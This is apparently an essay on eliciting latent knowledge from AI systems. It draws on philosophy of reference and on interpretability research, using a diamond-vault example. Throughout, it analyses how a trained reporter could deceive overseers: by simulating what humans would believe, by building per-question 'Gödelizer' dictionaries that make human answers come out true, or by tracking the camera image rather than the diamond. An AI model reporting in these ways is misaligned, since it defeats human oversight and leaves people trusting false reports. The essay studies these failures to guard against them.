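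The usual test is an interchange intervention, which gives part of a network the values it would have for a different input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two and then the third. For the input 2, 3, 4, it outputs 9. For the input 6, 1, 5, the first two numbers add up to 7. We run the network on 2, 3, 4 again, but give the part that we think stores the sum of the first two numbers the values it has for 6, 1, 5. If we are right, the network should now output 7 + 4, which is 11. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, scores a hypothesis by the proportion of examples in which the network's output matches the prediction.

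A hypothesis can score well on a limited set of inputs and still be wrong. For example, a system might receive two numbers, each 0 or 1, then store the first and output it. If we test it only on inputs where the two numbers are the same, the hypothesis that it stores the second number gets a perfect score, and even interventions on the stored number have the predicted effect. But for the input 1, 0, the hypothesis predicts 0 and the system outputs 1. In the SmartVault, the diamond's location and the camera image match in every case the owner can check, so researchers might label a part of the network "location of the diamond" when it actually tracks the camera image.

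To tell the two apart, researchers would need tests in which the image is false and they know where the diamond is. They can stage some of these by faking the image. But such tests cover only the kinds of deception they can devise, and a superhuman AI may have to report on others that they can't recognise. Researchers also have to propose the high-level model before they can test it, and Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among several faithful summaries.

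### When a map must exist

Wentworth and Lorell ask when someone can be sure that a translation exists, whatever concepts the other party uses. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that a human and an AI can both observe. Their theorem assumes that the human and the AI assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, though they may use different latent variables to explain them. The theorem then uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ.

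The first is mediation, which means that Λ accounts for the whole connection between the observations. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to determine Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit before we see the result. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For a gas in equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one portion give us almost no further information about those in a distant portion.

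Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable that mediates between the observations X₁ and X₂ determines any variable that is redundant between them. If the human's variable is redundant, X₁ and X₂ each contain its value. A mediator accounts for everything the observations share, so it must contain that value too. Therefore, if the AI's variables mediate between X₁ and X₂, the human's variable is a function of the AI's variables, however strange those are.

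They also prove a converse, that if the human's variable mediates but is not redundant, it is not guaranteed to be a function of the AI's. The AI might use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. The human's variable would then be a function of the AI's only if X₁ determines it. The same argument applies to X₂.

A biased coin shows how this works when the conditions hold only approximately. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Suppose the AI's latent variable is the bias, a number such as 0.62, while the human considers only which side came up more often in the first batch. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. The first batch determines the more frequent side, and the second batch usually indicates the same side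 unless the coin is nearly fair.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate that after seeing only the second batch, our uncertainty about which side came up more often is 0.058 bits on average. As a rough check, they note that a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so we would be in doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. These make up 6 per cent of the range and leave us uncertain by about 1 bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits. In the general theorem, the uncertainty that remains about the human's variable once we know the AI's is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. For the coin this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So an AI that knows only the bias can nearly always say which side came up more often, although it has no separate variable for this.

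The theorem also makes it less surprising that physicists kept the concept of temperature when they began explaining gases in terms of molecules. If a new theory's variables explain what distant portions of a gas have in common, temperature must be a function of those variables.

### Limits of the guarantee

The assumption of equal predictions is hard to meet when one party is superhuman, even though it applies only to X₁ and X₂ and the parties may disagree about everything else. *Condensation and relevance* gives scientific instrument readings as an example of where agreement might start, but an AI that knows more will often predict those readings better. An AI that models the bacteria in a patient's lungs may predict that today's cough will lead to a fever tomorrow when people would not. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the variables that connect coughs and fevers, although these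 are the cases in which people have most to learn from the AI.

Another problem is that the theorem bounds only the average uncertainty, so it can miss rare errors. Suppose a camera and a weight sensor both report every day that the diamond is in the vault, and on one day in 10,000 a thief has fooled them both. Either reading then leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. If mediation holds exactly, the theorem guarantees that the AI's variables determine the diamond's presence to within 0.003 bits. But a variable that never distinguished fake readings from real ones would also meet this standard, because it would be wrong only on the one day in 10,000 for which the owner mainly needs the AI.

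Even where the guarantee is strong, it establishes that a function exists but does not specify it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two parties still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

A whole ontology also has many variables, each relevant to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the approach to such cases. *Research directions in condensation* describes conditions under which two ways of organising the same observations should match variable by variable. One condition is that different variables are relevant to sufficiently different sets of observations. Without it, each variable in one system still depends on a small set of variables in the other.

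A random walk is a simple example of this weaker match. Suppose a person takes a step to the left or right every second. One model records the person's position at certain moments, and another records it at different moments. No variable in the first model equals any variable in the second, but the second model's positions shortly before and after noon nearly determine the first model's position at noon. Similarly, a human word might correspond to a handful of an AI's variables, and a search for a single matching variable would then fail even though a good translation exists.

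The theory still lacks realistic examples. *Research directions in condensation* describes an example built from sums of dice rolls as somewhat artificial. It also gives reasons to doubt that natural cases, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene, meet the stricter conditions. The SmartVault's camera image is such a scene.

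## Is there a fact about which translation is right?

In de Blanc's corridor, two translation maps scored equally well but gave opposite answers to the same question, and nothing in the agent's model favoured either. Some philosophers think that all translation is like this to some degree, because rival translations can fit all possible evidence and no further fact makes one of them right. If so, an AI's answer could be true under one translation and false under another, and there would be no point in asking which translation was correct.

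### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests it by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?". People agree when she points at a rabbit and disagree when she doesn't. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. She can't point at one without pointing at the others, so "gavagai" might apply to any of them.

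She could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If people say yes, the word seems to mean the whole animal. But she has to translate "the same" as well, and she could take it to mean "part of the same rabbit as". Then "yes" fits rabbit parts too. Quine thought a translator could always make such adjustments. In his view, even someone who knew every physical fact, including what people would say in any circumstances, would find nothing that made one translation right, so the problem isn't merely that the linguist lacks evidence.

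The philosopher Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that compound expressions narrow the choice of translation. Suppose people refuse to call a brown rabbit with one white foot a "white gavagai". If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, the foot should count. A defender of Quine can reply that "white" here means "part of a white animal", but then it needs another meaning when people describe snow. The rival translation still fits what people say, but it is more complicated, which counts against it only if simplicity is evidence of what people mean and not just a convenience for the translator.

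### Changing what every word refers to

Hilary Putnam gave a more general argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose the SmartVault contains only a diamond, a camera and a lamp. The diamond is on the pedestal, and the camera points at it. Now replace the diamond with the camera, the camera with the lamp and the lamp with the diamond, everywhere in the dictionary:

| Words | Ordinary dictionary | Shuffled dictionary |
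|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the lamp |
| "the lamp" | the lamp | the diamond |
| "is on the pedestal" | applies to the diamond | applies to the camera |
| "runs on electricity" | applies to the camera and the lamp | applies to the lamp and the diamond |
| "points at" | relates the camera to the diamond | relates the lamp to the camera |

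Every entry has changed, but no sentence changes its truth value. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is true under the shuffled dictionary because "the diamond" refers to the camera, and the camera is what "is on the pedestal" applies to. "The lamp is on the pedestal" is still false, because "the lamp" now refers to the diamond, and the shuffled predicate doesn't apply to that. "The camera points at the diamond" is true because "points at" relates the lamp to the camera. "Exactly two things run on electricity" is also still true. If π(a) is the replacement for a, the general reason is:

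a is F if and only if π(a) is among the replacements for the things that are F

The two dictionaries still agree on which sentences are true when the facts change. If a thief takes the diamond, "is on the pedestal" applies to nothing under either dictionary, and "The diamond is on the pedestal" becomes false under both. So even knowing which sentences would be true in every situation doesn't determine what the words refer to.

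This result should trouble the SmartVault's owner much less than it troubles philosophers of language, because an AI that used the shuffled dictionary would give him the same answers as one that used the ordinary dictionary. The translation map from the AI's states to answers would be the same function in both cases.

He should worry more about two other possibilities. The first is that rival translations could disagree about whole sentences, as Quine also held and as the mirrored maps of the corridor show on a small scale. The second is that a dictionary could match the ordinary one on every sentence people have checked but differ on the rest. In such a dictionary, "the diamond" might refer to whatever looks like a diamond on the camera image.

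### A dictionary that makes people right

Logicians define truth relative to an interpretation, which assigns things to a language's names and sets of things to its predicates. A set of sentences has a model if some interpretation makes them all true. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has a model, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. Putnam concluded in 1980 that if only our theory and observations determine the interpretation, an ideal theory that fits every observation can't be false, because some interpretation will make it true.

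We can describe training an AI to report its knowledge in the same terms. Suppose developers train a translator that links words such as "diamond" to patterns in the AI's network, and reward it when the sentences it reports as true match people's answers. Those answers are the set of sentences, and the patterns in the network are the things the words can refer to. Training then searches for an interpretation of the network that makes people's answers true.

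The intended dictionary earns high reward when people answer correctly. But suppose the training data include a fake camera image that deceived everyone, so the answer marked correct is that the diamond is on the pedestal. The intended dictionary makes that sentence false and loses reward. A dictionary that links "diamond" to the network's representation of the image makes the sentence true, so it earns more reward. A French speaker may object when an interpreter mistranslates her, but this training includes no such correction from the network.

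More data can expose some bad dictionaries. If the translator has linked "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs because they happened to appear together in training, a question about breakfast may reveal the mistake. But a translator could make a new dictionary for each question. It would work out what a person would say, then search the network for patterns that make that answer true. If the owner would say that the diamond is on the pedestal, the translator finds some pattern A that has some property B at that moment, and declares that A is the diamond and B is being on the pedestal. Such translators are nicknamed "Gödelizers".

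A Gödelizer never reports as true a sentence that its current dictionary makes false, so it passes one test of honesty, but its answers are the same as a human simulator's. It may not need to predict the person in a separate step if it can learn to produce suitable dictionaries directly. This possibility is untested, but it shows why rewarding model-theoretic truth is not enough.

One response is to aim for truth under the intended interpretation of the AI's beliefs. This asks for honest answers rather than truthful ones. One could pursue this by training the reporter on the work of interpretability experts, who study the mechanisms inside networks, in the hope that it learns their methods. It would also learn their mistakes, but it would at least have a reason to attend to the network's structure. However, the phrase "intended interpretation" doesn't explain what makes one translation the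 right one.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result about causal abstraction. Researchers often transform a network's internal state into new variables, carry out an interchange intervention on those variables, and then transform the result back. The transformation is usually linear, which roughly means it can rotate the space of internal states but not bend it.

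Sutter and colleagues studied the case without this restriction. They assumed that the network solves the task, that there are only countably many inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can be produced from every layer, and that the network's steps can be put in the same order as the algorithm's. Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task is a perfect summary of the network under some transformation. Since every input produces a distinct internal state, a complicated enough transformation can use each state to identify its input and rearrange the states however the algorithm requires.

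One experiment used small language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models were given a sentence in which one of two friends hands something over, and had to name the other friend. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible, non-linear transformation, it predicted the effects of interventions with 100 per cent accuracy, even in models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task. On a simpler task that compares pairs of inputs, the accuracy for random networks was over 80 per cent. The theorem doesn't cover the random networks because they don't solve the tasks, so the evidence for them is purely experimental.

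Another experiment is even more relevant to whether there is a fact to find. Two formulas always give the same output but use different intermediate steps:

(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

Sutter and colleagues trained a network to follow the steps of the upper formula. With a linear transformation, that formula scored almost perfectly, while the lower one scored only about 75 per cent. With a flexible transformation, the difference almost vanished. When they trained a network on the lower formula instead, the flexible transformation gave both formulas perfect scores. The researchers knew which formula they had trained each network to follow, but the unrestricted test couldn't identify it.

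When the friends' names in the test differed from those in training, the researchers could find no flexible transformation that worked for a random model. For a trained model they still found a perfect one, and linear transformations also did reasonably well. Testing on new cases can therefore expose a transformation that has merely memorised its examples, but not a translator that follows the camera image, because that rule works on new images too.

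### Do causes fix reference?

A common reply to Putnam is that causes, as well as true sentences, connect words to things. "Neptune" refers to a planet because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from them. The shuffled dictionary leaves out this history. Researchers could similarly follow a network through its training and note when an internal state began to respond to diamonds.

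Putnam replied that the causal theory of reference is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "Words refer to what causes their use" to our beliefs, the shuffled dictionary can reinterpret "refer" and "causes" so that this sentence is true as well. David Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the causal theory requires an interpretation to link words to the things that really cause their use, and that making a sentence about causes true isn't enough.

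Lewis seems right about this. Researchers can move a real diamond and observe which of a network's internal states change, whatever the word "cause" refers to. Such a test would rule out linking "diamond" to eggs. But an internal state usually has a chain of causes. The diamond reflects light, the light forms an image, and the image affects the network. The causal theory still needs a way to determine which link the state represents. In the SmartVault, a mistake about this would mean reporting the diamond's picture instead of the diamond. As with interchange interventions, researchers can distinguish the two only by using known fakes.

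### Natural properties and simple maps

Lewis's solution was that some properties, such as having a certain electric charge, are more natural than others, and that among interpretations that fit our usage equally well, the one with the most natural properties is correct. On this view, "is on the pedestal" doesn't mean "is a camera while a diamond is on a pedestal", because that isn't a natural property, even though the shuffled dictionary preserves every truth value. Being a rabbit is also more natural than being an undetached rabbit part, which would explain why the linguist's first guess was reasonable.

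Naturalness helps less with the choices that matter for an AI. "What the camera shows" is nearly as natural as "where the diamond is", and may be simpler to compute. Neither rule for counting lumps of clay seems more natural than the other. As Fodor pointed out, money is not a natural kind in physics, but people often ask about payments. Lewis thought naturalness was objective, but developers can measure it only by what seems simple in some language, which might be theirs or the AI's.

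The practical counterpart of Lewis's proposal is to limit the complexity of the translation map. This would exclude gigantic lookup tables, and a Gödelizer might exceed the limit if it had to construct a new dictionary for every question. But a strict limit can also exclude the right map, because identifying people in a model that contains only fields takes many steps, and some features of networks are not linear. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They are inclined to trust linear maps, whose success roughly follows the network's own performance during training, but they say they can't justify this formally.

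A simple reporter may also be the wrong one. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's assessment of proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, discusses cases in which a human simulator is much simpler and faster than a direct translator, which maps the AI's own conclusions into human concepts. Requiring the reporter to use the AI's internal state may not help, because its answers could depend on that state without translating anything the state represents. For example, the reporter could work out which situations a human would consider possible, given the video, and choose among them using the AI's state as a source of random numbers.

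### Charity towards whom?

Donald Davidson, who took up Quine's problem in the 1970s, thought an interpreter must be charitable. She has to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, or she couldn't begin to work out what they are. If someone says a word whenever it rains, the interpreter should suppose that the speaker knows it is raining, not that the word means "dry" and the speaker is always wrong.

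Charity doesn't rule out the shuffled dictionary, because it makes exactly the same sentences true. Davidson accepted this because he thought reference mattered only for its contribution to the truth of sentences. That is a good answer for the owner's purposes.

Charity makes the problem worse when it is applied to the wrong party. A translator that reinterprets the network until people's answers are true is as charitable as possible to the people. It should instead assume that the AI is mostly right about things in plain view. Even then, an interpreter who believes the faked image may find it charitable to attribute the same belief to the AI. On Lewis's better version of the principle, we should attribute to someone the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. If we had the AI's evidence of the robbery, we would believe that the diamond was gone, so we should interpret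 the AI as believing this too. But it is hard to know what evidence the AI has and what that evidence supports, since people who can't read a LiDAR scan don't know what they would believe if they could.

### When does an internal state count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turned some of these ideas into requirements that researchers could test. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model has no use for the winnings. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and they require four things of it:

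- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about matters where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it should obey the rules of logic and probability, and shouldn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** researchers should be able to read it in the same way for every subject.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in producing its output.

Each requirement is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Accuracy corresponds to Davidson's charity, but researchers can check it only on settled facts, where the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested probes that had been over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even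 though they had trained the probes on other negations. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. A test of coherence would have exposed this failure, but the experiments with CCS showed that coherence doesn't single out the model's own beliefs.

Uniformity would exclude a Gödelizer, because its dictionary changes with the question. Use could help distinguish the AI's belief about the diamond from its model of the owner's belief. If the AI relies on one state when it plans how to recover the diamond, and on another when it predicts what the owner will say, the first is the better candidate for its own belief. This test works only for an AI that acts on the vault, because what people believe may guide the output of a model that only predicts text as much as what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that nothing in a language model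 may meet their standards. In that case, they think, describing the model as having beliefs wouldn't be very useful, and an honest answer in the sense used so far would have nothing to match.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets researchers the more ambitious goal of interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or assigning a probability to the proposition that it is hot outside. We explain one another in these terms, and he expects them to be central to explaining AI too. The challenge he calls thought logging is to build a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because "diamond" and "vault" could both be active whether the AI believed the diamond was in the vault, wanted it there or was considering a story about it.

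Chalmers assesses current methods for this purpose alongside psychosemantics, the philosophical study of what gives an internal state its meaning. A thought log needs a theory of this kind because each entry puts the content of a belief into somebody's language. In the robbed vault example, the internal state's causes and use might justify the entry "believes that the diamond is gone". In the lumps of clay example, someone would still have to choose a way of counting before writing "believes that there are two things in the bag".

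## What does a term refer to when its theory is false?

The word "diamond" refers to something, even when an AI's belief about the diamond is hard to find, but a word from a false theory may not refer to anything. In the 1770s, many chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from anything that burned. If one of them had asked an AI that knew modern chemistry how much phlogiston a lump of charcoal contained, the question might not have been about anything. Whether it was about something depends on what connects a word to the thing it refers to, and the two main philosophical accounts of that connection often disagree about words from false theories.

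### Fitting a description or causing a name

On descriptive theories of reference, a term refers to whatever fits what its users say about it. David Lewis gave this idea an exact form in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. Suppose a theory T introduces a new term t and states everything else in words people already understand. Then:

t = the one thing x such that T(x)

For phlogiston, T might be the claim that x escapes from everything that burns, that air can absorb only a limited amount of x, and that metals lose x when they turn to powder on heating. Nothing meets all three conditions, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

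But few theories are entirely true. John Dalton, who introduced the modern atomic theory in the early nineteenth century, wrongly thought that atoms were indivisible and that water contained one hydrogen atom for every oxygen atom. If a term required a perfect fit, his word "atom" would have referred to nothing. Descriptive theorists therefore usually require only that something fit enough of the theory. Dalton's "atom" can then refer to atoms, but the theorists have to decide how much fit is enough. The problem is worse on the stricter view that a term's definition wholly determines its meaning, because changing the definition then changes what the term refers to (McDowell 2025). On that view, an AI with a better theory of illness couldn't tell us anything about what we call illness.

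Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to what people originally named or sampled, even if they describe it wrongly. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750, nobody could have told the two liquids apart, and people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But Putnam held that the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet, because those were the liquids people had used it for.

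People can refer to a thing even when they are seriously mistaken about it. Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, points out that someone who believes tigers are spotted, plant-eating dogs can still refer to tigers, because other people in his community can identify them. This suggests that someone with a false theory could still get true answers from an AI.

However, a causal theory may let terms refer too easily. Suppose "phlogiston" referred to whatever is responsible for burning. Things burn in air by combining with oxygen, so the word might then refer to oxygen, and phlogiston chemists would have been wrong only about its properties. By the same reasoning, "the angels that push the planets" could refer to gravity. A causal theory therefore needs some condition under which a term fails to refer.

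### Tiger or mammal?

It also has to explain how a sample determines a kind. Someone who introduces the word "tiger" by pointing at a tiger is also pointing at a carnivore, a mammal and a vertebrate, so the same act could have introduced a word for any of these. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to name the animal as a member of one kind. Kitcher answers that the speaker would refuse to apply the word to most other mammals, and that the word refers to the kind that best fits how the speaker is disposed to use it.

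Stanford and Kitcher's version of the causal theory, in *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms* (2000), associates a term with a range of samples, a range of foils (things the term does not apply to) and a set of observable properties. Roughly, the term refers to the underlying structure that the samples share and the foils lack, and that helps cause the properties. For example, using bears and horses as foils for "tiger" rules out the possibility that it refers to all mammals.

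This version also allows a term to fail to refer. Charcoal and sulphur both burn, but they are different elements and share no ingredient that escapes when they burn. A word for that ingredient therefore refers to nothing. It doesn't refer to oxygen, because the oxygen comes from the air and not from the samples.

Foils also help with the SmartVault, where the causal theory alone didn't determine whether a representation stood for the diamond or its image. People who use the word "diamond" would treat a photograph of a diamond as a foil, so their word refers to the stone. The owner is therefore asking about the stone, but researchers still have to find out which of the AI's internal states tracks it.

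### Dephlogisticated air

In 1774, the chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red powder made from mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He believed that a candle goes out when the air around it can absorb no more phlogiston, so he concluded that the new gas was air with its phlogiston removed. He named it "dephlogisticated air", but the gas was oxygen. On a strict descriptive theory, his name referred to nothing, because there was no phlogiston to remove, whereas a simple causal theory implies that it always referred to oxygen.

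In 1978, Kitcher argued that each verdict is wrong about some of Priestley's remarks. Priestley reported that his chest felt light after he breathed dephlogisticated air. In that sentence he meant the gas he had breathed, so he referred to oxygen and may well have been telling the truth. When he used "dephlogisticated air" to mean whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air, he referred to nothing.

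*Genes* explains how one expression can do both. According to Kitcher, scientists generally intend to refer to natural kinds, to things they can specify, and to whatever others refer to. These aims can conflict, and a scientist may prioritize different ones on different occasions. To decide what a particular remark refers to, we should look for the hypothesis that best explains why the speaker made it, given the speaker's beliefs, aims and surroundings.

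A translation map for Priestley's questions would therefore have to change with the context. Kitcher's method still excludes the Gödelizer, because it chooses the interpretation that explains the question, even if the expected answer is then false.

Suppose Priestley had shown an AI a jar of his gas and asked whether dephlogisticated air absorbs phlogiston from a candle. A human simulator would say "yes", as Priestley would have. An AI that took him to mean the gas in the jar would say "no", because the gas combines with the burning wax and there is no phlogiston to absorb. The second answer is true of the gas he asked about, though his theory implies the opposite.

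The method works best when one intention clearly dominates. Priestley believed that the gas in his jar and air without phlogiston were the same thing, so he often had no reason to intend one more than the other. In such cases, the best explanation of his remark may not depend on one intention more than the other.

### Newtonian mass

Newton's word "mass" had no reason to fail in the way "phlogiston" did, because the theory of relativity contains two quantities that fit it well. Rest mass stays the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass grows with speed:

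relativistic mass = γ × rest mass

At 0.8 times the speed of light, γ = 1/√(1 − 0.8²) = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. At everyday speeds, γ is so close to 1 that nobody before the twentieth century needed to distinguish relativistic mass from rest mass. Newtonians believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true of relativistic mass at any speed, and that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass.

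Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, concluded that there was no fact about which quantity the Newtonian word referred to. It partially denoted both. To evaluate a Newtonian sentence, we read it first with one quantity and then with the other. It is true if it is true on every reading and false if it is false on every reading. Otherwise it is neither, and here the verdict is "undecided". For an electron that has accelerated from rest to 0.8 times the speed of light, the method gives these results:

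| Sentence | Relativistic mass | Rest mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mass is greater than zero. | true | true | true |
| Its mass has grown. | true (by a factor of 1.67) | false | undecided |
| Its mass has more than doubled. | false | false | false |
| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity. | true | false | undecided |
| Its mass does not depend on its speed. | false | true | undecided |
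| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass does not depend on its speed. | false | false | false |

Some questions therefore have definite answers despite the word's ambiguity. The bottom row shows that joining two undecided sentences can produce a false one. No single quantity has both properties, so Newton was wrong to combine them, even though each claim is true of some quantity. Similarly, "its mass has grown or it has not" is true on both readings, although neither half is true on both. An AI that evaluated each word or clause separately would miss these results, so it has to keep to one reading throughout a sentence.

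Partial denotation means there are several translation maps instead of one. If s* is the actual state of the world, the answer to a question is settled when c(s*) is the same for every map c. In the lumps of clay example, "there are two things in the bag" is undecided if one acceptable rule gives two and another gives one, but "there is at least one thing in the bag" is true under both.

But the verdicts depend on which readings we allow. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* defends defining mass as a body's resistance to acceleration. At 0.8 times the speed of light, an electron resists a sideways push 1.67 times as strongly as it would at rest, but it resists a push in its direction of motion γ³ times as strongly, or about 4.6 times. If we accept resistance in the direction of motion as a third reading of "mass", "its mass has more than doubled" changes from false to undecided. The physicist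 Matt Strassler treats the failure of Newton's F = ma in some circumstances as a reason to reject relativistic mass, which would leave fewer readings.

Adding a reading can make a settled sentence undecided, but never the reverse. If we allowed every dictionary a Gödelizer could invent, hardly any sentence would be settled. The method needs a short list of serious candidates, which has to come from people's past use of the word.

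### The islanders' first aeroplane

A term's past use can leave more than one candidate for what it refers to, even when nobody's theory has failed yet. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, adapts Mark Wilson's example of islanders who call the first aeroplane they see a bird. In Jackman's version, birds are the only things that fly on an isolated island, and the islanders call them "aves". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive.

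If the islanders first see an aeroplane in the air, they call it an ave. When it lands and they discover that it is a machine, they conclude that some aves aren't alive. But if they first see it on the ground, they say it isn't an ave, and when it takes off they conclude that things other than aves can fly. In both cases, the islanders think they are using the word as they always have. Yet "ave" ends up meaning "flying thing" in the first case and "bird" in the second, only because of where the aeroplane was when they first saw it.

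Wilson thought that a word's extension, the set of things it applies to, should depend only on what we can reasonably extrapolate from a community's practice at the time. On this view, before the islanders saw an aeroplane, their word didn't settle whether aeroplanes were aves. Jackman instead defends temporal externalism, on which later use helps to determine what earlier speakers meant, so if the islanders eventually apply "ave" to aeroplanes, they meant "flying thing" all along.

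Jackman also gives an example from biology. Naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for zebras in Kenya, and soon gave a different name to those in what is now Zimbabwe. They later found that the two types interbreed and merge gradually into each other. If they had explored the area in between first, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones do not. The truth of "Grant's zebra has striped feet" would therefore have depended on the explorers' route, though "Grant's zebra has stripes" would have been true either way.

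Jackman argues that explorers in 1823 could affect what someone had said in 1820 without causing anything in the past. When a lottery ticket wins, it becomes correct to say that its owner bought the winning ticket five days earlier, although the draw didn't change the purchase. This is a good reply to the charge of backwards causation. But buying a ticket commits its owner to the result of a particular draw, and it is less clear that using a word commits people to whatever later speakers do with it.

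Jackman also objects that partial denotation treats two kinds of case alike. The islanders could come to apply their word to aeroplanes, or not, without making a mistake either way. Someone who unknowingly uses one name for a pair of twins is confused, and no later use could show which twin the name had meant. This distinction matters if we want to know what people meant, but it doesn't help an AI that has to answer today. Suppose three gulls and an aeroplane fly over the island before anyone has decided about aeroplanes. If "three" means exactly three, "three aves flew over" and "four aves flew over" are both undecided, but "at least three aves flew over" is true.

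### Laudan's list

Scientific realists take the success of science as evidence that our current theories are approximately true and that their central terms refer. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists, as counterevidence, twelve theories that were successful but whose central terms, by present standards, referred to nothing. The list includes theories of the crystalline spheres that carried the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric, the vital forces of physiology and the aether through which light waves were supposed to travel.

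The aether is particularly awkward for realists. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as waves in an aether implied that the shadow of a circular disc has a bright spot at its centre, and experiments confirmed this surprising prediction. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell considered the aether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity. The atomic theories of the time were much less successful, although atoms exist. If past scientists could be so successful while using terms that referred to nothing, we may be doing the same.

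Psillos calls this argument "simple but powerful", and it does refute the assumption that a theory's success guarantees that its terms refer. But Laudan's list leaves out the successful theories whose terms we still accept, so we can't use it to calculate the chance that "gene" or "electron" will fail to refer. Laudan concedes that a proper test would require extensive research into the history of science.

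Some realists restrict their claim to mature sciences. Laudan answers that they usually define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones as special cases, which makes the claim true by definition. *In defense of convergent realism* (Hardin and Rosenberg, 1982) offers two other replies. A theory might be approximately true even if its central terms don't refer, or we might adopt a looser account of reference that lets more of the old terms refer. For example, "aether" might refer to the electromagnetic field, which does much of what physicists wanted the aether to do. But Stanford (2003) thinks such defences of past theories do little to support realism. If a term can refer even when its theory is badly wrong, then knowing that our own terms refer tells us little about whether our theories are right.

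Other philosophers look for continuity in the relations that theories describe. Phlogiston chemists recognised that burning and the rusting of metals are the same kind of process, and that smelting reverses it. Modern chemists agree, but explain all three by the gain or loss of oxygen. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find substantial continuities of this sort between phlogiston and oxygen chemistry, and between the caloric and kinetic theories of heat. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, agrees that phlogiston theory got some of the causal structure right. He thinks that some of its central terms can count as referring, but that realism shouldn't depend on whether they do.

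This last reply seems the most useful for question answering, because it predicts which old questions will still have true answers. Someone who denied that phlogiston exists could truthfully tell a phlogiston chemist whether charcoal would turn the powder left from burning a metal back into metal, but not what phlogiston weighed.

The list also gives less reason to doubt everyday words. "Fever", "burning" and "hot" stayed in use after scientists abandoned the theories of humours, phlogiston and caloric, because people had plenty of samples of fevers, fires and hot things. Most of the terms that failed named hidden causes that nobody had ever sampled. The SmartVault's diamond is hidden too, but only on this occasion, and the owner has seen diamonds before. Laudan's argument gives him little reason to worry about the word "diamond", though it gives more reason for caution about words for the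 unseen causes that people use to explain disease, the economy or one another's behaviour.

### When an AI has the better theory

Historians who decide that Priestley sometimes referred to oxygen already have the better theory and can check one another's work. People who ask questions of an AI that knows more than they do are in Priestley's position. He never accepted the new chemistry, although its defenders could show him their experiments. If an AI reported that one of our own central terms refers to nothing, we might have even less evidence than he had for judging whether the claim was right.

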